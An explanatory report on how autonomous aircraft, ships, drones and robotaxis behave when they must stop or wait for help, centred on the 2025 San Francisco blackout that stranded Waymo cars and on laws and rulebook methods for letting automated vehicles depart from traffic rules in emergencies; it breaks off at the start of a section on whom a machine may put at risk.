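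*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency by October 2026. One success in one attempt would be unsurprising even if the system failed half the time, so confidence in it has to rest mainly on Garmin's flight tests and analysis of possible failures.

### Ships that drift

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

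The code, as set out in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), applies the idea of an ODD to individual systems and uses the term "operational envelope" for what the whole ship can do. If fog blinds the cameras, the camera system is outside its ODD, but a ship with good radar may still be inside its envelope. The code calls this a degraded state, and the ship may carry on. A ship that can't stay inside its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state. If the situation becomes too severe for the fallback state, a contingency plan takes over.

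The code contains no standard list of fallback states, so the company seeking approval for a ship defines them, and the authorities of the country where the ship is registered approve them. Dropping anchor, holding position with the engines and heading slowly for open water are plausible choices. The ship's records should set out when it enters each state and what it then does. The company has to assess the risks of each state, and the ship may need more than one independent option at any time. A fallback state should also not create an intolerable risk. This test is stricter than the UN's test for cars, whose "mitigated risk condition" can be a halt in a traffic lane.

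Some provisions deal with particular emergencies. If a security incident cuts communications, the ship should enter a fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure contact returns. After a fire in a compartment essential to controlling the ship, the ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state. The anchor has to work without anyone on deck, and the power supply has to last as long as the ship is in the fallback state.

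The water in mid-ocean is too deep for anchoring, so a ship that loses propulsion there drifts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far it is from land. A ship drifting towards the coast at 2 knots from 10 nautical miles out would run aground after five hours. A tug travelling at 12 knots from 50 nautical miles away would arrive in a little over four hours, leaving less than an hour to attach a line. If the ship started 6 nautical miles out, it would run aground after three hours, before the tug arrived. A designer could therefore accept drifting on the open sea and require a second engine or a working anchor near the coast. The code allows this by letting fallback states vary with the phase of the voyage.

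Fallback states cover failures and conditions that designers have anticipated. For an unspecified hazard, the code relies mostly on people. Contingency plans are also written beforehand, but the company's emergency procedures should allow changes to those plans as needed, and every ship must have a human master with the means to intervene. That master may be on shore, and if the link fails, the one person who could improvise can no longer intervene. Nearby crews may not be able to help much either. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships*, most autonomous navigation systems can't yet interpret sound signals or radio calls from other ships, and the code does not yet require them to.

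### How long the machine can wait for help

| Machine and fallback | How long it can hold the safe state | Who is exposed | Can a human reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm, frozen | Indefinitely, unless it has trapped someone | The trapped person and the rescuers | Usually within minutes |
| Humanoid, sitting or lying down | Indefinitely once it is down | People within about a body length during the descent | Yes, but it may be unsafe to approach until the power is off |
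| Drone, hovering | Minutes, until the battery runs low | People below | Not until it lands |
| Aircraft under Autoland | In the air, until the fuel runs out; on the runway, indefinitely | People on board, on the runway and in other aircraft | Only those on board until it lands |
| Ship, anchored or drifting | Hours or days, depending on weather, depth and distance from land | Any crew, other ships and the coast | Immediately if there is a crew; otherwise often after hours |

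A machine can rely on waiting only if it can stay safe until help arrives. A ship that can drift safely for five hours is in trouble if the tug needs six, while a stopped factory arm with nobody under it can wait all weekend. If people reach the machine in time, they can improvise where its software cannot. They cannot reach a drone in the air, so its software has to find a way to land without them.

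Waiting can also rule out better options. Suppose a hovering drone has eight minutes of battery left, the nearest safe landing site is five minutes away, and the operator wants one minute in reserve. The drone can wait two minutes for its link to return. If it waits four, it can no longer reach the site and will have to come down on whatever is within range.

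## What can people do when a driverless vehicle is stuck?

More people can help a stopped robotaxi than a drone in the air or a drifting ship. Staff in a control centre can send it guidance, firefighters can get in and drive it away, and passengers can at least get out. This usually works when one car in a city is stuck. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many Waymo cars to request help at once that the company's staff could not keep up.

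### Advice and remote driving

Remote staff can either advise a vehicle that keeps driving itself, which is called remote assistance, or steer, accelerate and brake it over a wireless link, which is called remote driving. For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in 2026. Nearly all said that their staff only advise, but Tesla's staff can also drive the vehicle at up to 10 mph.

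When a Waymo car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a human agent. At a traffic light that is out, for example, it requests confirmation that it is safe to cross. The agent answers only that question, and the software can use the answer or reject it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), nobody watches the car before it sends the request. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) describes systems in which staff choose between possible paths for the car or draw one on a screen.

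The agent sees the scene largely through the car's own cameras. If a manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, EU rules require the car to show that person its interior and surroundings (Kröger and Brettin, 2026, *Automated vehicles*).

A slow connection is a bigger problem for remote driving than for remote advice. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels 1.7 metres in the shorter delay and 2.8 metres in the longer one. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car stopped at a junction can usually wait that long for a yes-or-no answer.

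The line between advising and driving is less clear than the companies suggest. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. This seems right, because a car that needs to be told the colour may have no good way to check the answer. All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

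Staff do not always answer a car's request for help in time. Several companies told Markey's office that a car unable to communicate with staff in time is often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. However, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars wait for a response if staff are merely busy. A car that requests help at a junction therefore waits there.

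### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E and left nearly a third of the city without electricity. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed.

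The sequence below combines Waymo's filing, city records from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Reply Comments* (2026), and the mayor's text messages, reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross without notable problems |
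| 2:20 | The first firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, but a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:32 | Firefighters are sent to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
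| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine there |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of problem robotaxis than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing doesn't give the patient's condition, so the harm from the delay is unknown.

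Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so at least one local account was wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other 63, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, in its account of a March 2026 city hearing. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

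Waymo notes that the 1,593 stops include some caused by congestion or other drivers rather than dark signals. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. The fleet coped with most junctions, but a single blocked street can delay a fire engine.

The city found 42 reports of robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls. One dispatcher was on the phone for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Emergency calls that day were already about 40% above average. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the robotaxis' effect from that of the power cut, but thinks staff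 under-reported incidents because they had more urgent work.

In its filing, Waymo blamed the volume of requests, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from the company. The two causes would need different remedies, since more staff would not help a car that can't reach them.

### Twenty agents for 800 cars

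A small change in how often cars need help can overwhelm a support centre. If 800 cars driving through a blackout each sent a request every ten minutes, and an agent took 30 seconds to answer each one, the requests would keep 40 agents constantly busy. These figures are invented, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene.

The fleet sends 80 requests a minute and each agent can answer two, so the company needs 40 agents. With only 20, it can answer 40 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 40 every minute.

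The backlog eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. This happens when 400 cars are waiting and the other 400 send 40 requests a minute, as many as the agents can answer. Although nothing is wrong with the cars, each then waits about ten minutes for every ten minutes it drives.

Even 40 agents would leave some cars waiting, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies a formula that call centres use to plan their staffing, called Erlang C. The chance that a request has to wait is

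P(wait) = X / (S + X), where X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A).

Here N is the number of agents, A is the number of requests per minute divided by the number that one agent can answer per minute, and S is the sum of Aⁱ/i! for i from 0 to N − 1. In this example A is 40, so about a third of requests have to wait with 45 agents and about 9% with 50.

Far fewer people are needed on ordinary days. Goodall assumes that a car needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California disengaged in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes. A fleet of 800 cars would then need help about twice an hour, which would give a single agent about ten minutes of work. Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all needed a remote driver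 at once, the entire national staff could help only about one in eight.

A company saves money by sharing agents among many cars because those cars rarely need help at the same time. A blackout, flood or earthquake removes that advantage. Many cars can need help at once because the event affects the whole area and the cars all run the same software. A fleet of 829 ordinary taxis would have had 829 drivers to decide when to cross. In Daw and colleagues' model of support centres where requests arrive in large batches, the number of staff needed grows in proportion to batch size.

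In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. Part of one city would occupy more than half of them if it needed the 40 agents in the example. Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and most of them would be idle the rest of the time. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car sent a request every 20 minutes instead of every ten, 20 agents could roughly keep up.

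After the blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a region as having lost power, so that cars there ask a person for confirmation less often at dark traffic lights. It also added an alert for sudden surges in these requests, which should help it react sooner. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Dropping some of them removes a human check at junctions where it might occasionally have mattered.

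The fix also applies only to dark traffic lights. An earthquake would raise different questions, such as whether a cracked road is passable, and the cars might send thousands of them within minutes. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

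A more general remedy would be to limit how long a car waits for an answer. After a minute, it could pull over if there is room, or turn away from the junction. This might fail in a traffic jam. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. An agent who deals with each car separately can't easily work out that order.

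### Returning a stopped car to traffic

Confirmation from a person is enough when a car is only uncertain how to proceed. If the car has performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, somebody has to find out why it stopped and decide whether it can safely move. Kröger and Brettin examine this decision for privately owned automated cars and group nearly 30 reasons for such a stop into three classes.

The first class is failures within the ODD, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link, or sudden ice. The second is reaching or exceeding the limits of the ODD. The third is causes that were "unconsidered by design". These include hazards the designers could have foreseen but overlooked, combinations of events they either never imagined or dismissed as too unlikely, and hazards they planned for that turn out to be more severe than they assumed. The San Francisco blackout is an example of the last kind,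 since Waymo's procedure for dark signals had worked in smaller outages.

The classes are not clear-cut. Kröger and Brettin put flooding under failures within the ODD, although Waymo has excluded some flood-prone conditions from its ODD. But the cause affects what an operator can do. A car with a broken sensor needs a repair, while one that stopped for heavy rain can wait until the rain ends. If nobody considered the cause in advance, there may be no test for whether it is still present.

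The remote operator first has to understand what is happening inside and around the car, and talk to the passengers if necessary. The operator then checks whether the cause of the stop is gone and plans how the car will rejoin traffic. If the manoeuvre the car proposes won't work, the operator may have to devise another, which the automated driving system (ADS) checks. In some cases the operator has to switch off the ADS, take control, watch how the car behaves and later hand control back.

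A remote operator helping a stuck car gets most of their information from the car that has just failed. The operator may also have little to do for hours and then face several stopped cars at once, and people tend to make mistakes in these conditions. Kröger and Brettin call this paradoxical, because engineers built the system to remove human error and now rely on a human to rescue it.

National rules differ on what people may do when a driverless car is stuck. In Germany, the operator approves a manoeuvre the car proposes, or suggests another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, if the automated driving system can't move the car, only a driver who is physically present may move it.

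EU rules allow a car to leave a minimal risk condition once a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. But Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules on how the car should rejoin traffic, whether it may drive on with a partial fault such as the loss of its backup power, or how to remove it if the fault remains. Manufacturers have to cover these cases in their operating manuals.

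The remote operator has to choose between leaving a faulty car in a motorway lane and driving it slowly to safety, though the connection could drop on the way. Both risks may be unacceptable, and there is no rule for choosing between them, even though the decision could have legal consequences.

Kröger and Brettin worked through only five of the reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so their study identifies decisions an operator may face but doesn't measure how often operators get them wrong. They also leave out fleets, in which more cars may need to stop than the shoulder has room for.

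### What people at the scene can do

San Francisco's firefighters follow a series of steps when a robotaxi is in their way, each of which takes somebody away from the emergency. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and a staff member tries to move it remotely. If the car still can't move, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it.

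Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. It knows of two times that first responders moved a car by hand during the blackout, while the city counts at least four. At the hearing, Waymo acknowledged the city's position that moving disabled robotaxis should not be first responders' job.

Passengers can do less. Waymo tells them to stay seated with their seatbelts on if the car cannot proceed, but they may get out if they judge it best. They can contact support through the car's screen or the app, and support staff contact them when the software detects an interruption. Transport Topics reported that during the blackout, one passenger tried for about three minutes to reach support, then gave up and walked the last couple of blocks home. Getting out on a motorway or in a flood would be far more dangerous than on a city street.

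Emergency crews had struggled to get through to Waymo before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, the city sent several messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid an area. Its dispatchers then spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. A Waymo car also blocked a street that first responders were trying to use at a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFist (2026) reported that a CNN investigation in June 2026 documented hundreds of alleged incidents, some involving interference with emergency crews.

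These records show that driverless vehicles keep causing obstructions, but not how often per mile or how that compares with human drivers. People also double-park and block fire engines, though a firefighter can usually tell them to move.

### What California and Texas require

Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has required companies to staff an emergency phone line and fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link. If an emergency official electronically marks off an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also adopted rules in 2026 that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds.

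Texas relies more on planning. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires a company to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. The company must also give the authorities a plan explaining how first responders can contact a support specialist, tell whether the vehicle is driving itself, and move or tow it. The specialist must be available whenever the vehicle is operating, but the statute sets no time limit for answering and has no equivalent of California's two-minute rule.

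California's limits would have helped in the blackout if Waymo had been able to meet them. Dispatchers' 31 calls averaged about five minutes, mostly on hold, compared with the 30 seconds now allowed. On Grant Avenue, the city sent its first message at 5:32 p.m. and the first fire crew arrived at 5:36, so a two-minute limit would have expired before the crew got there. However, a car may be unable to leave an area when the company orders it to, for example if it is stuck behind other stationary cars.

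Despite the new duties, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked the state for tougher standards during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

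Waymo argues that the blackout was an extraordinary event, during which the city advised residents to stay home. Two human-operated services, the BART rail network and the city's light rail, also had to cut service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). At the hearing, the company took full responsibility for the communication failures. But it had told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address, because its cars had handled most dark signals and it had already made improvements. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that less human involvement would make the cars safer. The queue calculation partly supports Riggs, since every unnecessary request takes an agent's time from a car that needs help.

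San Francisco wants companies to prepare emergency plans that they expand as their fleets grow, consult local agencies on them and test them in joint exercises. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later, but at the hearing it still declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

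The city has the better argument on data, because an emergency planner can't choose a route for ambulances without knowing which junctions the cars are likely to block. The city asked the CPUC to consider disaster planning early in its rulemaking. The CPUC's first proposed decision, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers exemptions, permits, disclosure of ODDs, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on emergency plans.

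## May a machine break a traffic rule to avoid harm?

A stuck robotaxi can sometimes get moving only by breaking a traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down bus. If it stays in its lane, it blocks the road, possibly with an ambulance in the queue behind it. On a narrow street, a car may have to put two wheels on the pavement to let an ambulance through. A car that obeys a red light while a fire spreads towards it endangers its passengers.

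Human drivers often break traffic rules to avoid harm, and few people blame them. But the law mostly excuses them afterwards rather than giving permission in advance, which is little help to an engineer who has to write the software before the emergency happens.

### How the law excuses people

Pilots and ship masters have advance permission to depart from the rules in an emergency. Under the US flight rule 14 CFR 91.3(b), a pilot in command may deviate from the rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must report the deviation in writing if the FAA asks. At sea, Rule 2(b) of the international collision regulations requires masters to consider special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules necessary to avoid immediate danger. Under Rule 2(a), obeying the other rules does not excuse neglecting a precaution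 the circumstances require. A master who relies on right of way and holds course into an avoidable collision can therefore be at fault.

British traffic law makes explicit exceptions for emergencies in some rules but not others. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, described these exceptions in a joint consultation paper in 2018. Orders for bus lanes let a car enter for as long as necessary to avoid an accident. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, someone who drives on a footpath has a defence if they can prove that they did it to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. The Highways Act 1835 also forbids driving on the pavement but contains no explicit exception, so the same swerve can have a written defence under only one of the two Acts.

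If a rule has no exception, a driver might plead necessity, the claim that breaking the law was the lesser evil. English judges are wary of this defence because it could encourage people to break the law whenever they think that is reasonable. In *Buckoke v Greater London Council* (1971), Lord Denning imagined a fire-engine driver who passes a red light on a clear road to save a man from a burning house. Denning accepted that the driver would have no defence, but thought he deserved congratulations rather than prosecution. Courts have since accepted a narrower defence, called duress of circumstances, for someone who reasonably fears death or serious injury and responds proportionately.

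For minor breaches, drivers mostly depend on prosecutors' discretion. The Law Commissions give the example of a child who runs out too suddenly for a car to stop. They write that no prosecutor would use the 1835 act against a driver who swerved onto an apparently empty pavement to avoid the child. Failing to swerve could even be careless or dangerous driving.

### Why software can't rely on forgiveness

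A prosecutor can judge one event after it has happened, but a programmer needs a test that works for every future event and uses only what the car can measure. "To save life" has to become something like a predicted probability of injury, and somebody has to choose the threshold. There is little precedent to guide that choice. The Law Commissions found very little case law on the life-saving exception, mainly because prosecutors use their discretion not to bring such cases.

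Even a numerical rule such as a speed limit is hard to translate into code. In a US experiment that the Law Commissions describe, a person drove at the speed limit for just over an hour, and 52 programmers wrote code to count the speeding offences from the recorded data. Their counts ranged from 0 to 932. The programmers had made different choices about how much leeway to allow and when one offence ended and the next began, and they did not even have to decide whether an emergency justified the speed.

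A software exception to a traffic rule is also a decision that someone made calmly, perhaps months before the emergency. People accept that drivers act in the heat of the moment, but they worry more about a programmer settling the same question in advance. A prosecutor who would overlook one driver's panicked swerve might not overlook a company policy that allows thousands of similar maneuvers.

Some developers told the Law Commissions that a car should brake rather than swerve if swerving would break a road rule. One stakeholder compared the car to a tram, which nobody expects to leave its rails to avoid a person on the track. The comparison is weak because a car can steer. A 2018 UN resolution also recommends that automated vehicles try to tolerate other road users' errors safely, so a developer whose car merely follows the rules may not have done enough.

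### Germany's answer: stop, then ask a person

Germany's act on autonomous driving came into force on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). It requires a vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if it could continue the trip only by breaking traffic law. On its own, this rule would leave the car behind the broken-down bus until somebody towed the bus away.

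Under the government's bill, published as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the stopped vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene to a "technical supervisor". This person may be elsewhere and does not have to watch the car continuously. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre by itself. The supervisor may also suggest a different one, but the vehicle has to check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. The explanatory memorandum gives the examples of driving around a crashed car through the oncoming lane and passing a traffic light stuck on red.

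This gives a person on land something like a ship master's power to depart from the rules. It also avoids most of the programming problem, since the software only has to find a possible manoeuvre and a person judges whether the circumstances justify it. According to the Bundestag document, the supervisor must be a human being and not an organisation because a company's internal structure might interfere with the supervisor's duties. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from a German industry association, proposes allowing companies to fill the role as well, so that they can divide the work among staff and supervise larger fleets. That would help a company cope with a surge of requests, but it could make it less clear who decided to break a rule.

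The procedure is too slow for a sudden emergency. A car at 50 km/h reaches an obstacle 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds, and no supervisor could study the scene and reply that quickly. The memorandum excludes such cases from the procedure and leaves the vehicle to handle them alone. But the same list of technical requirements includes both compliance with traffic rules and an accident-avoidance system that gives priority to human life, without stating which prevails if avoiding a crash means crossing a solid line.

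The procedure can also fail in a slower emergency. A car at a red light near a spreading fire could ask for permission to go. But if the fire has cut off the mobile network, the car loses its secure radio link, and the bill then requires it to enter a minimal risk condition, so it stays at the light. Even with a working network, its request may have to wait behind hundreds of others, as requests from Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

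### Britain's answer: consult on each exception

In their British consultation, the Law Commissions considered writing exceptions to traffic rules into the software. They asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within the usual tolerance, or edge through pedestrians (TransportXtra, *Law review for automated vehicles*, 2018). They chose narrow questions because they found concrete cases easier to discuss than a general principle.

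The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart later published an analysis of the replies. On the pavement question, 124 people and organisations responded.

| Reason for mounting the pavement | Respondents who expressly supported it |
|---|---|
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | 70 (56%) |
| To avoid a collision | 64 (52%) |
| To keep traffic flowing | 46 (37%) |

Supporters mostly argued that a machine should have the same options as a human driver. Opponents doubted that it could use them safely. Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, expected that swerving would extremely rarely be the best action on urban roads with a 30 mph limit. It pointed out that a car might not detect people coming out of buildings and could be hard to control after hitting the kerb. In a separate poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 respondents, or 80%, wanted automated vehicles never to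 mount the pavement. One of them noted that deaf or blind people might not know that an emergency vehicle was nearby.

The objections apply much more strongly to swerving at speed than to making room for an ambulance. One trade body suggested a limit of about 5 km/h on the pavement. At that speed, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in less than 70 centimetres. Pedestrians can see it coming, and a mistake is likely to do far less damage.

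About 60 of the 123 respondents wanted automated vehicles never to exceed the speed limit, and a similar number thought speeding might sometimes be necessary. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists and found that 85% would let automated vehicles speed for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision. But 68% would also let them speed to keep traffic moving, so support for speeding was not limited to emergencies.

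The Law Commissions described a dilemma over whether a car should edge through pedestrians. If people know that a car will always stop for them, they can trap it. A car that creeps forward can clear a path, but only because it might touch someone who doesn't move. The same behaviour would be terrible if the people in the road had gathered around a casualty, and a machine may not be able to tell the difference.

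The consultation did not produce an agreed list of exceptions. According to a UK government document, the Law Commissions eventually recommended that the government set up a forum on how road rules and the Highway Code should apply to automated driving. This result is modest, but the replies to the consultation show why it was hard to go further. Britain's draft principle on obeying traffic law is part of a broader test of careful and competent driving.

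### Ranking the rules

Once someone has decided which rules matter most, engineers need a way to put that decision into software. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer.

In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores every possible trajectory. A trajectory that complies scores zero, and more serious violations score higher. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. Designers then rank the rules, but they may leave some pairs unranked, which makes the ranking a partial order.

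Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r on which x does worse (r(x) > r(y)), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ on which x does better (r′(x) < r′(y)). If the rules form a single ranked list, the better trajectory is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where the two differ.

Suppose a car has stopped behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line, and an ambulance is waiting behind the car. The car can stay where it is or cross the line for four seconds. Three rules apply, and the scores used here are invented.

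| Trajectory | C: energy transferred to people in a collision | D: delay to the ambulance | L: time over the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 60 seconds | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 4 seconds |

If C ranks above D and L, but nobody has ranked D against L, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should cross or stay. The two trajectories tie on C, crossing is better on D, and staying is better on L, so developers may choose either behaviour. If a regulator ranks D above L, the car crosses. But if a cyclist is approaching in the other lane and crossing would transfer 5,000 joules to the cyclist, the car stays, because C outranks both other rules.

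The ranking makes the exception explicit, so regulators and the public can debate it before an accident. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulations to set the priorities after public discussion. These priorities can be contentious. In one of their examples, avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault takes priority over avoiding other collisions, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle.

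A strict ranking also has a practical weakness: even the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Crossing into another lane always carries some risk. If C counts expected energy, even a one-in-a-billion chance of the 5,000-joule collision gives crossing a score slightly above zero, so the car stays behind the van however long the ambulance waits. Designers would have to treat very small risks as zero, and choosing that threshold requires the same judgement that the ranking was supposed to settle.

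Under a rulebook, a car may break a rule only to prevent a harm that another rule measures. If no rule covers fire, a car threatened by fire at a red light will wait, because waiting breaks no rule and leaving would break one. Engineers could add a rule about fire, but Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is generally guaranteed to preserve the existing ranking of trajectories only if it has the lowest priority. A rule about danger to life needs a high priority, so adding it could change decisions that engineers have already tested.

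### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Not all experts on automated vehicles think the law should come first. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of the 35 experts they contacted, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts watched a video of an automated car catching up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking, although the opposite lane was empty. A passenger in the car was on the way to an important meeting.

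The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why, then sorted the answers by predicted action and reason. Some experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because its software would obey the lines. Others expected the passenger to take control and overtake. Several also argued that the car itself should overtake. Only one, the expert on law, explicitly said that it should stay behind.

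The experts disagreed partly about what safety required. Some thought following the cyclist was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre. Others thought a car lingering behind would stress the cyclist and disrupt traffic, which could create new risks. One expert said overtaking would be legal in Britain if the cyclist was slow enough, and so saw no conflict between the law and common sense.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first and obeying the law should be the default, with limited exceptions when obedience conflicts with more important values. Their expert interviews are weak support for applying this to emergencies, because the scene was routine and the main benefit of overtaking was saving time. The questions also asked for predictions, so an expert who didn't say what the car should do may still have had a view. The paper also describes one expert as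 a strict rule-follower but elsewhere lists the same person among those in favour of overtaking.

### When every car has the same exception

Judges' objection to a necessity defence applies even more to companies. A company earns more when its cars keep moving, so an exception for emergencies could gradually become an exception for delays. Wayve, which develops driving software, usefully distinguished the two in its reply to the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, arguing that mounting the pavement to keep traffic flowing had nothing to do with public safety.

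Records can help enforce that limit. German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, which authorities can use to spot a build-up of them, according to the Bundestag document. Transport for West Midlands, a regional authority in England, suggested that swerving onto the pavement to avoid a collision should be a reportable event that an independent body could investigate. Such reports would resemble those the FAA can demand from pilots and would show whether a supposedly rare exception had become routine.

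Exceptions can also make cars harder to predict. Pedestrians feel safe on a pavement partly because they don't expect a car there. The road-safety charity Brake told the Law Commissions that sudden manoeuvres onto pavements should never be allowed, although it accepted slow, demonstrably safe ones to let emergency vehicles pass. But strict obedience can surprise people too. If a car doesn't pass a broken-down van, drivers behind it may lose patience and overtake both. Predictability is a good argument against sudden swerves, but it is a weak argument against crossing a line slowly with an indicator on and a clear view ahead.

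Scale is a more serious problem. Suppose 3,000 cars each cross a solid line once a day, and their shared software misjudges the oncoming traffic once in 10,000 crossings. A single driver with that error rate would make that mistake about once every 27 years, but the fleet would make it roughly every three days. Several cars might also make the same mistake in the same place, for example by all mounting the same pavement when they detect a siren.

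However, a ban also applies to the whole fleet. If the software can never cross a solid line, every car behind an obstruction waits, and so does any ambulance behind them. Companies can reduce the risk of an exception by trying it first in a few cars, at low speed and with human approval, and can withdraw it from the entire fleet if it goes wrong. A person can't approve a split-second swerve in time, so companies have to justify allowing one with simulation and track tests.

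## Whom may a machine put at risk, and whom must it help?

A car that crosses a solid line or drives onto the pavement to avoid hitting one person may endanger another. Its software therefore follows some rule about whom it may endanger, even if nobody at the company discussed one. A machine may also have a duty to help people who are already hurt, whether or not it hurt them.

### Three duties

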